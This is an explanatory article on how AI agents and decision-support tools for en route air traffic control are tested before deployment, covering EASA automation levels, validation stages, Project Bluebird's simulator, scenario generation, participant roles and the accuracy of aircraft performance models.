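# Testing AI decision-support systems for air traffic control with simulators and human controllers before deployment

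## Air traffic control, decision-support tools and the stages of testing

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them along their routes in good order. Controllers on the ground watch the traffic on radar, decide what each aircraft should do next and instruct its pilots, mostly by radio. Researchers have tried for more than five decades to automate part of this work, first with hand-written rules and in recent years with machine learning. An error can kill hundreds of people, so before such software influences a real flight, air traffic organisations try it on simulated traffic, have working controllers and instructors judge it, and run it alongside live operations without giving it any authority. The most fully documented programme of this kind is Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University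 of Exeter.

### What an en route controller does

En route controllers manage aircraft during the upper part of the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Each controller or small team is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with defined sides, floor and ceiling. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS's London Area Control Centre, which has 32 base sectors, merges neighbouring sectors to balance the workload. Between 5 and 15 merged sectors are typically open at any time. One tactical controller normally runs each, often with a planning controller. The tactical controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planning controller works further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave.

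Controllers move traffic by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to individual aircraft. Pepper and colleagues built their simulator around eleven clearances modelled on those in common use at London. Four control an aircraft's direction: fly direct to a named waypoint, fly a given heading, turn by a given number of degrees, or hold the present heading. Another four control height, including an instruction to descend and be level by a given waypoint. Two set the speed, and the last is an instruction to contact the next sector on its radio frequency.

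Every clearance must respect the separation minima. According to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, NATS teaches new trainees that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An aircraft at flight level 330 (FL330, about 33,000 feet) may therefore pass directly beneath another at FL340, but two aircraft at the same level must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft meet neither minimum. A conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody intervenes.

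Controllers look for conflicts well in advance because they have little time to act once one has developed. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a pair 40 miles apart at the same level will breach the separation minimum in a little over two minutes. Controllers usually have more than one way to resolve a conflict. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb and another is crossing above it. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft, which is safe but leaves the first aircraft short of the level it needs, or turn the crossing aircraft to pass behind the first and let the climb continue. The better choice depends on the other traffic, on fuel, and on where each aircraft has to be when it leaves the sector.

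That last condition comes from coordination, the agreement between two sectors on the transfer point, level and estimated time at which a flight will pass from one to the other. A controller who misses an agreed level creates a problem for the neighbouring sector, whose own plan may have no room for it. Software could therefore avoid every loss of separation and still control traffic poorly.

Aircraft do not fly exactly as predicted. Pepper and colleagues list among the causes the aircraft's mass, the airline's procedures, the local wind, and what the pilot intends to do and when. Two flights with identical clearances can climb at quite different rates. Controllers allow for this by aiming for ensured separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. A tool tested only on aircraft with perfectly predictable paths has therefore been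 tested on an easier problem than the real one.

### Four kinds of tool

Software can be used at several points in this work, so systems called "AI for air traffic control" may have little in common.

Conflict detection is the most limited form of decision support. The software computes each aircraft's future path from its position, flight plan and clearances, and marks pairs of aircraft whose paths come too close. The controller judges whether the warning matters and what to do about it. Air traffic centres use these tools every day.

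Conflict resolution tools also propose a remedy, such as a turn or a new level, which the controller may accept or ignore. This advice is much harder to test than detection. A conflict often has several safe solutions, so testers cannot simply compare the advice with a single right answer, and safe advice may still interfere with the controller's plan. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that systems in current operation predict flight paths and identify conflicts but do not suggest what to do. They name ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol (the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management), as the closest any system has come to automating the decision.

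Traffic-flow planning works on a larger scale, hours or days ahead. Planners adjust departure times and routes so that no sector or airport receives more traffic than it can handle. Individual controllers still separate the aircraft that reach them. Flow-planning tools are in use, and the best-known recent one is SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started using around Washington in September 2026.

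The most ambitious kind of tool is an agent that controls a sector itself, taking in the traffic picture, deciding what to do and issuing the clearances. "AI agent" here means any software that proposes or issues instructions to aircraft, whether it uses rules, optimisation or machine learning, and however much authority it has. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents built with Project Bluebird's simulator. Some use rules, search or optimisation, and others use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. All of this is research in simulation, and Pepper and colleagues call certified operational deployment "a significant long-term challenge".

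Carvell and colleagues also make the broader claim that no system in use anywhere automates the controller's decisions. Two systems that appeared in 2026 might look like counter-examples, and SMART is the larger. In *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, Broderick (2026) reported in November that the FAA had rolled out an AI-powered air traffic system across the country, presumably the same tool. But according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, the FAA said that SMART cannot take control of aircraft and that FAA staff review every recommendation.

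The other candidate is in Singapore, where the civil aviation authority is developing a tool for the control tower. According to The Straits Times' *New AI tool being developed to automate air traffic control services*, it will calculate the safe gap between two departures, which ranges from 60 to 180 seconds depending on the aircraft, and show the controller a countdown. Controllers now make this calculation largely in their heads. They would still authorise each take-off, and the tool was not yet in service in February 2026. The claim therefore appears to hold in late 2026, though providers may not publicise everything they run. ARGOS seems most likely to become the first exception.

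Half a century of research has produced little that controllers use, and Carvell and colleagues largely blame the research itself. In their view, academics simplified the task to suit the technique they wanted to apply, until the problem they solved was no longer air traffic control. Pepper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, call the safety-critical nature of the work the most significant barrier, because it demands exceptionally high assurance. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Realistic simulators and proper examinations would deal with the first problem. The second would remain even for an excellent agent, because someone would still have to show that it was excellent in situations that no test had included.

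### EASA's levels: who decides and who acts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the human and the machine. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA set out three levels, each with two sublevels.

At Level 1 the system assists a human, who makes the decisions and carries out all the actions. It either augments the person's view of the situation (1A) or helps them choose a decision or action (1B). An AI-based conflict detector would probably belong in 1A and a resolution adviser in 1B. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, while the human oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3, advanced automation,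 the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a human monitoring remotely as a safeguard (3A) or with no human involvement (3B).

The same agent could fall under more than one level. It is at Level 2 if it runs a sector while a controller watches every clearance and can step in. Without the controller, it is at Level 3, even if its code is unchanged. The level also affects what a test must show. A Level 1 tool should be tested together with the controller, since a tool that gives good advice can still make a distracted or over-trusting controller perform worse. At Level 3B, the test must show that the agent is safe by itself.

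Simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, according to the *A.3. Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research. AI is expected to be necessary only for more complex tasks.

EASA is still revising the scheme. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described a Level 0, below the other three, for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision. The 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2 and left out reinforcement learning and rule-based AI, which are among the methods used for Project Bluebird's agents. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, covers both methods and Level 3.

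### From simulation to operation

Developers usually take a tool through five stages, each of them closer to real traffic than the last.

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-time simulation | Simulated traffic runs faster than the clock, normally with no people taking part | Does the tool keep aircraft apart, and at what cost in delay and fuel, across a very large number of situations? |
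| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Controllers use the tool, or watch and judge it, in simulated traffic at clock speed | Do trained controllers find its behaviour safe and sensible, and can they work with it? |
| Shadow mode | The tool receives live data, but its outputs have no effect on real aircraft | Does it still perform on today's traffic, with the gaps and errors of real data? |
| Limited live trial | Controllers use the tool on real flights within tight limits of place, time or function | Does it help when controllers carry real responsibility, and can they fall back safely without it? |
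| Operation | The tool enters regular service and its users monitor it | Does it go on performing as traffic, procedures and the software itself change? |

The stages come in this order largely because controllers' time is scarce. Pepper and colleagues report that their simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. At 50 times real speed, a thousand hours of traffic in one sector take 20 hours of computing. A controller would need the full thousand hours to work through the same traffic, and no training college or control centre could easily spare that time. It therefore makes sense to find crude failures with automated tests and use controllers to assess what those tests measure badly.

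Nobody in this field seems to think the first stage could replace the second. Automated runs can count losses of separation, fuel burned and clearances issued. Pepper and colleagues argue that such methods are insufficient alone because they cannot capture the situational judgements of trained controllers. They compare their case with self-driving cars, where developers have relied heavily on generating large numbers of test scenarios. One could reply that human judgement is inconsistent, while an automated measure is at least repeatable, even if it captures only part of good controlling. In practice the two kinds of evidence are useful for different questions, and Project Bluebird collects both.

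The stages also do not always run in order. If a tool fails in trials with controllers, its developers revise it and return to fast-time simulation, and whenever they change a tool already in service, they test it in simulation again. Project Bluebird's published trials of agents belong to the first two stages. Its simulator has a live data feed that can reproduce current traffic with little delay, which is a technical precondition for shadow mode, but Pepper and colleagues say that deployment in live operations is beyond the scope of their work.

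European research projects fit these stages into a common framework, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). According to a blog post, *what is e ocvm* (2007), Eurocontrol developed it with research partners in 2004, building on a five-step approach from an earlier European project called MAEVA. *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)* (Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco, 2006) calls it a "standard" to be applied to all European research and development in air traffic management. Validation here means checking whether a proposed way of working meets the need that prompted it, as distinct from checking whether the finished software matches its specification, which is usually called verification.

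The methodology follows a concept through numbered phases: identifying the need (V0), defining the scope (V1), exploring feasibility (V2), pre-industrial development and integration (V3), industrialisation (V4), deployment (V5), operation (V6) and decommissioning (V7). Teams use fast-time simulation mainly in V1 and V2, human-in-the-loop simulation in V2 and V3, and shadow mode and limited live trials mostly late in V3. These pairings are approximate because the phases describe a concept's maturity, and a team can use the same technique in several of them.

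Most of the experiments are over by V4, when a manufacturer builds the product that controllers will use. The experimental results apply to that product only as far as it behaves like the prototype. In a machine-learning system, behaviour depends on the trained model as well as the code around it, so retraining on newer traffic data can produce a system that no controller has yet tested.

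## How a simulated test is built: traffic, scenario files and human roles

An air traffic simulator keeps a list of aircraft and repeatedly moves each one a short distance. To turn that loop into a test, someone has to supply the traffic, connect the agent and decide what the human participants may do. Project Bluebird's simulator is a digital twin of the London Area Control Centre, which means that the project builds and updates it with data from the real centre.

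### One run, step by step

A run starts when someone loads a scenario, which fixes the airspace, the aircraft and their flight plans, the wind, and the levels agreed with neighbouring sectors. For traffic from a past date, Pepper and colleagues also load that date's sector boundaries. The software stores each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and airspeed, along with its callsign, current clearances, filed route and the sector that controls it.

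BluebirdATC, the open-source version of the twin released in 2026, advances in steps that typically last six seconds, according to Project Bluebird's *The bluebird_dt digital twin*. NATS's surveillance system updates its picture of real traffic about as often. Six seconds is slightly coarse for measuring separation. Two jets on crossing tracks can move more than a mile relative to each other in one step, so the log could show 5.01 miles for a pair that actually passes 4.98 miles apart.

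At each step, the agent receives the state of the traffic and can issue one or more clearances. In the full twin, it is given a wind forecast, such as the Met Office forecast available to working controllers, while the simulator moves the aircraft through a different wind field that the agent does not receive. For past dates, that field comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of historical weather from observations and models. Researchers can also make up the forecast or the wind field.

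The agent sends its eleven types of clearance to the simulator as data, so the test does not cover radio technique. "Fly heading" takes one number, while a descent to be level by a waypoint needs both a level and a waypoint. For that descent, "when ready" lets the aircraft choose its own best starting point, and "now" makes it start down at once. The list has no instruction to join a holding pattern, and Pepper and colleagues expect to need more clearances when they model the busier airspace around London's airports. The data interface may also make the agent look better than it would over the radio. A human controller speaks to one aircraft at a time on a shared frequency, whereas software could instruct five aircraft in the same six-second step unless the simulator makes it send instructions one at a time.

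A simple program simulates the pilots. It waits before acting on each clearance, as a real crew would, and researchers can also set it to misunderstand an instruction. The trajectory predictor, the model that computes where each aircraft will be, then moves the traffic. It draws each climb, descent or cruising speed from a range learned from past flights, so two runs of one scenario can unfold differently. The agent may use the same model's average prediction to plan, but the aircraft it controls will deviate from that prediction.

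Finally, the simulator logs the state of the whole system, and the loop starts again. Anyone can use the log to replay the run later and stop at the moment something went wrong.

In a Bluebird run, the user can simulate one or more sectors while aircraft everywhere else follow their recorded or live paths. When an aircraft comes under the control of a simulated sector, the trajectory predictor determines its path until it leaves the airspace. The agent therefore receives traffic in the same order and at the same levels as real controllers delivered it.

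The arrangement has a weakness at the sector's edge, because replayed aircraft follow their recorded paths whatever happens around them. If the agent sends a flight out 2,000 feet below the agreed level, no controller in the next sector will make room for it, and a replayed aircraft may fly through the same spot. A researcher then has to decide whether to count this as the agent's failure, since a real controller might have moved the other aircraft in time. Pepper and colleagues' software also lets people control the adjacent sectors during a run, which solves the problem but takes up more controllers' time.

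### BlueSky, ESCAPE and BluebirdATC

BlueSky, from Delft University of Technology, is probably the easiest air traffic simulator for an outsider to use. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2016), in *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, complained that almost every study of a new air traffic concept finds that the concept helps, but nobody can tell which concept helps most because each study uses its own traffic, measures and simulator. Their remedy was a free simulator with open code and data, which a doctoral student with a simple computer could use within an hour of downloading it.

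BlueSky is fast. In 2016 it handled 600 to 800 simultaneous aircraft on a standard PC, and in *A Radically Open Source, Open Data, No License Approach*, Hoekstra, Ellerbroek and Sun (2025) report more than 10,000 in fast time. They also warn that its console, though reconfigurable, is not a controller's working display, and that BlueSky comes with little sector data, so users often have to enter it by hand. It therefore suits automated runs better than tests with controllers.

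ESCAPE, Eurocontrol's simulation platform, gives controllers realistic working positions and runs in real time so that they can try out new airspace or procedures. Pepper and colleagues list it among the simulators that do not combine uncertain aircraft behaviour, links to operational data, and interfaces for AI agents and human examiners. This gap seems real, although they were describing one that their own product fills.

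BluebirdATC should let outsiders try part of that combination. Project Bluebird planned to leave out proprietary and licensed components, and its package for training agents, *Bluebird Gymnasium*, comes with five airspaces called X, Y, I, Xplus and Springfield. A researcher can start a run in a few lines of Python. One call resets the sector, and another submits an action and returns the new state and a reward. The package's sample agent issues random clearances, so its performance is a useful lower bound for a first attempt.

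### What a scenario file holds

BlueSky's scenarios are plain text, so they show most clearly what a simulator needs. Each line has a time, a ">" sign and a command, and the program carries out the command when the simulated clock reaches that time. `CRE` creates an aircraft from its callsign, type, latitude, longitude, heading, altitude and speed. `SPD` changes its speed, and similar commands change its heading or level or add a waypoint to its route. This short file sets up two aircraft at FL330 whose tracks cross at right angles:

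```
# Crossing tracks, same level, no wind
00:00:00.00>CRE EAST1,B744,0,-0.6667,90,FL330,294
00:00:00.00>CRE NORTH1,B744,-0.7333,0,360,FL330,294
00:01:00.00>SPD NORTH1,262
```

The tracks meet where the equator crosses the Greenwich meridian, a point chosen because a degree of latitude or longitude there is about 60 nautical miles. EAST1 starts 40 miles west of the crossing point and NORTH1 starts 44 miles south of it. The speeds look too low because BlueSky treats them as calibrated airspeed, which is roughly what a cockpit instrument shows. In thin air, an aircraft flies much faster than that. At FL330 in standard conditions, 294 knots on the instrument is about 480 knots through the air, and 262 is about 432.

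Ignore the last line for a moment. Both aircraft cover 8 miles a minute, so after *t* minutes they are 40 − 8*t* and 44 − 8*t* miles from the crossing point. Because the tracks meet at a right angle, Pythagoras gives the distance *d* between them:

*d*² = (40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 8*t*)²

The distance between the aircraft is smallest after 5.25 minutes, when EAST1 is 2 miles past the crossing point and NORTH1 is 2 miles short of it. They pass 2.8 miles apart and are less than the 5-mile minimum apart for about 44 seconds. If NORTH1 flies at 432 knots from the start, it covers 7.2 miles a minute, and the second term becomes (44 − 7.2*t*)². The smallest distance is then 5.9 miles, after about five and a half minutes, so there is no conflict.

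The last line of the file slows NORTH1 after a minute, which leaves 5.4 miles between the aircraft. Slowing it after two minutes would leave 4.8 miles, which is a loss of separation. The new speed has to take effect within about 95 seconds, even if NORTH1 could slow down instantly. An agent that issues this clearance at 80 seconds succeeds if the simulated pilot obeys at once and fails if the pilot takes 20 seconds to respond.

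Wind missing from the forecast can make the same solution fail. Suppose the forecast is for still air, and the agent slows NORTH1 at the start, expecting the aircraft to pass 5.9 miles apart. If EAST1 actually meets a 20-knot headwind and both aircraft hold their ground tracks, they pass 4.7 miles apart. A controller aiming for ensured separation would probably reject the speed change for this reason and put one aircraft 1,000 feet lower.

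The file above tests very little besides separation. It contains no sector boundary, agreed exit level or neighbouring sector, so an agent could solve it by turning NORTH1 around. The Bluebird twin adds these conditions to the traffic. Its scenarios can also be written in JSON, a common structured text format. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) generated JSON files for the twin with one entry per aircraft, giving when it appears, its route, its speed class and, in the full version, its first and last flight levels. The project's earlier tools, which ran on BlueSky, also took JSON scenarios, with sector maps in a separate file (Project Bluebird, *Installation Instructions*). BluebirdATC's package description specifies no file format and has the user load a scenario by category and name.

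### Where the scenarios come from

Instructors at NATS's training college wrote about 30 practice exercises for new trainees, set in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt them in the Bluebird twin. Agents may run these any number of times, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each practice exercise contains conflicts designed to test a particular skill, so an instructor who sees an agent fail can usually tell what it failed at, which is hard to find out any other way.

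Hand-written exercises, however, are slow and expensive to produce, and they contain only the difficulties their writers thought of. An agent may also learn to handle Medway without learning air traffic control more generally. The versions for agents are easier than the originals in some respects. The levels at which aircraft enter and leave are fixed in advance, the software automatically updates the flight strips (the controller's record of each flight), and researchers can switch off the wind for agents that cannot handle it. Two agents' results on the same exercise are comparable only if both had the same settings.

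Recorded traffic has more variety than any instructor could invent. NATS has data on more than 20 million flights since 2016, including odd routes, late arrivals and slow climbers. But the recordings show traffic that controllers had already made safe. Conflicts that were solved inside the simulated sector reappear, because the agent now has to solve them, but conflicts that controllers solved upstream are missing. Overloaded sectors are also rare, because flow planners and supervisors work to prevent them, and an ordinary month contains few emergencies. Gould and colleagues cite researchers who dealt with part of this problem in the early 2000s by adding extra interactions to recorded traffic.

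Random generation can produce any number of scenarios. The Bluebird generator varies traffic density, conflict geometry, weather and the conditions at the sector's edge, in real or invented sectors. Each scenario has a seed, a number that makes the random generator produce the same sequence again, so a developer can fix an agent and rerun the exact scenario it failed.

The generator varies only the features its designers chose. Radio failures, airspace incursions and cabin decompressions still need manual set-up in the twin, although Pepper and colleagues plan to automate them. Random traffic also lacks the patterns of real traffic, such as a morning wave of arrivals or an airline's habit of descending late. Much of the research uses very simple scenarios. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trained agents to turn aircraft in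 scenarios with two aircraft, and to change an aircraft's level in scenarios with only one. Such scenarios are reasonable for studying a training method, but they do not test how an agent would handle a busy sector.

Language models are the newest source of scenarios. AirTrafficGen uses one to turn a written request, such as three aircraft in trail with a fourth climbing through their levels, into a scenario file. It first reduces the sector's routes to a graph whose points are 20 nautical miles apart. A jet moves one point per time step, and a slower turboprop takes two steps to move one point. Two aircraft interact if they occupy the same point at the same time or swap points in one step. The prompt contains the routes, the request, and instructions to find where the routes meet, place the aircraft, and check the result for unwanted interactions before answering.

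Gould and colleagues first tested whether models could avoid interactions between aircraft altogether. They used ten artificial sectors, each with seven routes and seven intersections, and put all the aircraft at one level. With 30 aircraft, random placement produced an average of 28.4 interacting pairs, compared with nearly 21 for Kimi K2, 16 for GPT-4.1 and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 produced none with 30 aircraft or fewer. All the experiments in the paper cost less than 150 dollars in total.

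The models had more trouble producing a given number of interactions. When Gould and colleagues requested between one and five interacting pairs among ten aircraft, most models did no better than random placement, although GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 stayed close to the target. These models date from August 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. This task also may not need a language model. Random placement of ten aircraft gives 2.9 interacting pairs on average, and a program can count them instantly, so it could generate random scenarios until it finds one with the right number. This method would almost never produce 30 aircraft with no interactions, and it would not work for requests that can only be expressed in words.

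The method looks most useful for requests made in words. In one example, two aircraft conflicted and a controller could have solved the problem by stopping one of them at FL280. Asked to make the scenario harder, the model added an aircraft that occupied FL280, as an instructor might have done. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep 30 aircraft apart, but corrected its scenario after Gould and colleagues told it which pairs interacted.

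The 20-mile grid is too coarse to guarantee a conflict, though. In the crossing example, EAST1 and NORTH1 both start about two grid points from the intersection, and both count as fast whether NORTH1 flies at 480 knots or 432. AirTrafficGen would record the same interaction in both versions, although the aircraft lose separation in only one. Someone still has to run the finished scenario in the full simulator to check whether they do. Gould and colleagues have yet to ask controllers, in a formal trial, whether the scenarios are realistic or test what the request intended. Until they do, language models seem best suited to drafting scenarios that an instructor then corrects.

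A serious test needs more than one source of traffic. Hand-written exercises suit an examination, and recorded traffic suits testing whether an agent copes with an ordinary day. Generated scenarios are better for finding unexpected failures.

### Who takes part, and what they may do

A run with human participants needs rules about who may operate or change each part of the simulation. The table shows one workable way to divide these permissions in a formal test. Practice sessions can have much looser rules.

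| Role | Task | May see | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller under test | Controls the sector, with or without advice from a tool. An agent that runs the sector itself takes this place | Radar display, flight strips, any advice | Clearances in the sector |
| Controller of an adjacent sector | Delivers aircraft to the tested sector and accepts them from it | Traffic in the adjacent sector, agreed transfer levels | Clearances there, and transfer levels by agreement |
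| Pseudo-pilot | Plays the pilots | Their own aircraft and the instructions they receive | How and when aircraft respond, within a script |
| Instructor | Watches and grades the controlling | The controller's display, and the agent's plan if there is one | Nothing during an examination |
| Assessor | Reaches the final judgement | Instructors' reports, recordings | Nothing |
| Human-factors observer | Studies the controller's workload, attention and trust in the tool | The controller, the display, the log | Only the timing of questions |
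| Developer | Builds and repairs the agent | Logs and reports, after the run | The agent, between runs |

Carvell and colleagues' examinations of agents involved only some of these people. An instructor watched each 30-minute run and wrote a report, a separate assessor weighed the reports, and the developers used the comments to improve their agents. The human version of the course also has a pseudo-pilot, who talks to the trainee over a simulated radio. With an agent in the controller's place, a human-factors observer had no one's workload to study, and Carvell and colleagues left human factors out of the assessment for the time being. That observer becomes necessary once a controller uses the tool, because the traffic may look fine even when the controller has stopped checking the advice.

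Outside an examination, people can do more than watch. Pepper and colleagues' software lets qualified controllers inspect an agent's plan, take over individual aircraft and replay a run, using a display modelled on the operational one.

Inspecting an agent's plan helps to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. If an agent does nothing about EAST1 and NORTH1 for the first minute, the radar display does not show whether it has planned a speed change or has not detected the conflict. Falcon, one of Project Bluebird's agents, optimises a complete path for every aircraft, and the simulator can draw those paths on the screen and mark the points where Falcon plans to issue clearances. Agents that choose one clearance at a time may have no plan to display. Even a displayed plan is only the agent's current one and may change at the next step.

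A controller can take over an aircraft to test how the agent handles traffic it did not arrange. For example, the controller might deliberately turn NORTH1 the wrong way and then hand it back to the agent. This test matters for any tool that will share a sector with people, because people will do things the tool did not predict.

BlueSky has commands to pause, resume and fast-forward the simulation, and to save the current situation as the start of a new scenario. An instructor who sees something odd can save that moment, and a developer can rerun it twenty times with small changes. Moving NORTH1 back by three miles would show whether the agent can still resolve the conflict when the positions change or has only learned a response to a familiar picture. Unlike a rerun, a replay only plays back the log, so it cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

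BluebirdATC offers several of these functions over a network connection. Project Bluebird's *The REST API for BluebirdATC* lists functions for finding and loading scenarios, advancing the simulation, reading its state, submitting actions to individual aircraft and saving the logs. A browser display is also available. Neither this description nor those of the other two packages mentions an observer role or any other division of permissions. As described, a person watching in a browser and an agent controlling the traffic are both users of the same server. A team that wants an observer who can watch but not submit actions will have to write that restriction into its test procedure or the software.

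### How watching and stepping in change the result

Controllers may behave differently when an instructor is watching, whereas an agent will not, provided that the instructor only watches. With a colleague taking notes behind them, controllers may check a tool's advice more carefully than they would at the end of a quiet night shift, or accept it more readily because they think the experimenters want them to. Either would distort a measurement of how much people rely on the tool. Neither Carvell and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues report measuring such an effect, and they had little reason to, since their published trials tested agents. Teams that test tools with controllers could at least vary how they observe, by watching some runs from the room and recording others to review later.

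Questions during the run can distort the results more. If the observer asks "Have you seen NORTH1?", the controller will look at NORTH1, and the run no longer measures whether the controller would have noticed it unprompted. Stopping the clock to ask about the whole picture gives away less, but it interrupts the work and gives the controller time to think. Pausing can also help software, because an optimiser that keeps calculating while the simulated clock is stopped gets computing time that would not be available in real traffic.

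Intervention changes the result most. Suppose an instructor loses patience after one minute and slows NORTH1. The aircraft pass safely, and the log shows no loss of separation. But the agent still had 35 seconds in which the same speed change would have worked, and after that it could have used a turn or a change of level. There is no way to tell from the run whether the agent would have done any of these, so the case can't fairly be counted as either a success or a failure for it.

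The team can agree before the test when an instructor may step in. It can also record the time and reason for every intervention, so that the log shows where the agent's own performance ends. It can then rerun the scenario from the same seed without the intervention and compare the two runs. That comparison works cleanly only if the simulator sets each aircraft's random behaviour at the start. If it draws new random numbers with every clearance, one extra instruction may change how all the later traffic flies, and the second run becomes a different test. This comparison is impossible in live operations, because the controller has to step in and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

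Developers also affect results, even when they are not in the room during the test. Carvell and colleagues kept the examination exercises hidden from the agents, but developers need the examiners' descriptions of what went wrong to make improvements, so each report reveals a little of the hidden test. A team that retests a repaired agent should include some exercises that no earlier report has described.

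## Checking the simulator against real traffic

A thousand simulated hours without a loss of separation are weak evidence that an agent is safe if every Boeing 737 in the simulator climbs at the same rate. Simulator errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. If simulated aircraft descend too slowly, the agent may miss exit levels it would have met in practice, and its developers may spend months fixing a fault that exists only in the simulator.

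These errors affect some conclusions more than others. If every simulated descent is a little slow, the error applies to both agents being compared, and the better one will probably still rank higher. But the same runs can't reliably estimate how often either agent would lose separation in service. Even the ranking can be wrong if one agent has come to depend on a peculiarity of the simulator. Pepper and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods, when trained without random variation, learn the exact paths that simulated aircraft fly and then perform poorly with real traffic.

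### Accuracy and fidelity

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, distinguish two properties of Project Bluebird's digital twin. Accuracy is how closely it matches recorded data, on a chosen measure and within a chosen limit. Fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, meaning whether it includes the relevant things in enough detail and whether they behave plausibly. A simulator that models descents well but leaves out thunderstorms, which controllers deal with all summer, may still be accurate on every flight in a fair-weather test set.

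Accuracy is easier to measure than fidelity because developers can compare the simulator's output with the recordings. To judge fidelity, they rely more on people who know the work. Marc Thomas of NATS told Karp and Iannotta, writing for the magazine Aerospace America, that controllers shown the twin sometimes objected that an aircraft would not have entered at that point or that a sector was the wrong shape.

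The recordings can also be wrong, so Keane and colleagues check the twin in layers. They compare the processed data with the real world, the twin's replay with the processed data, and the trajectory predictor with the replay. This helps distinguish labelling errors from bad predictions. In one common error, the data list a "descend when ready" clearance as "descend now". The predictor follows the label, so the simulated aircraft descends at once, while the real one stayed level for several minutes. Listening to the radio recordings would take too long at this scale, so the team uses radar tracks to find when each aircraft began to descend and corrects the label.

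### The aircraft model

Most trajectory predictors start from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model from Eurocontrol. *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted reference of its kind and names OpenAP as an open-source alternative. BADA computes an aircraft's rate of climb or descent from an energy balance. Without its temperature correction, the equation is:

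*dh/dt* = [(*T* − *D*) × *V* / (*m* × *g*)] × *f*(*M*)

Here *h* is altitude, *T* thrust, *D* drag, *V* true airspeed, *m* mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The last factor depends on the Mach number *M* and gives the share of the spare energy that goes into height rather than speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the rate of climb is negative.

Controllers do not know an aircraft's mass, which affects its climb rate. According to the equation, an aircraft 10% heavier than expected climbs about 9% more slowly, even before counting its extra drag. If the expected rate was 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft is about 900 feet lower than expected after five minutes, which is nearly the whole vertical separation minimum.

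BADA uses one standard set of values for each aircraft type, so it doesn't reproduce the variation between real flights. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) compared BADA's climb for the Boeing 737-800 with 50 real climbs. BADA's climb took 499 seconds, while the real aircraft's times to reach FL300 had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds. An aircraft flying at 420 knots covers about 6.5 nautical miles in 55.5 seconds, so the place where a climbing 737 reaches a given level can easily shift by more than the lateral separation minimum.

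Descents vary even more, because they depend heavily on airline and airspace procedures. In *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) found that changing only the mass in BADA cannot reproduce this range for the 737-800. They kept BADA's equation but replaced its fixed drag and airspeed with curves learned from radar data, and the twin uses this method.

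Aircraft transmit their airspeed but not their drag, so the method works backwards through the equation to find the drag that would explain each observed descent. This inferred drag also absorbs any error in the assumed mass or thrust. Each flight's drag curve then becomes an average curve plus a weighted sum of standard shapes:

*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + *α*₁*φ*₁(*h*) + *α*₂*φ*₂(*h*) + …

The airspeed curve has the same form. Hodgkin and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the weights. To create a new flight, the simulator draws weights from this distribution, builds the two curves and puts them into BADA's equation. Setting every weight to its average gives the most likely path, which agents may use for planning. Climbs work the same way, with thrust in place of drag.

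The physics rules out some absurd flights, but the method also limits how unusual a simulated flight can be. It keeps only enough standard shapes to account for 80% of the variation in the data, which smooths out sudden changes. It also rejects any descent curve that falls more than 5% outside the range seen in training. A simulated 737 can therefore be only slightly slower than the slowest one in the data, which come from three months of 2019.

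### Reproducing the college's simulator

The exercises from NATS's training college need a different aircraft model. A conflict that an instructor designed between two climbing aircraft depends on how they climb in the college's simulator, and it may disappear if one climbs faster in the twin. That simulator uses a predictor called ACE, which Project Bluebird reproduced in the twin.

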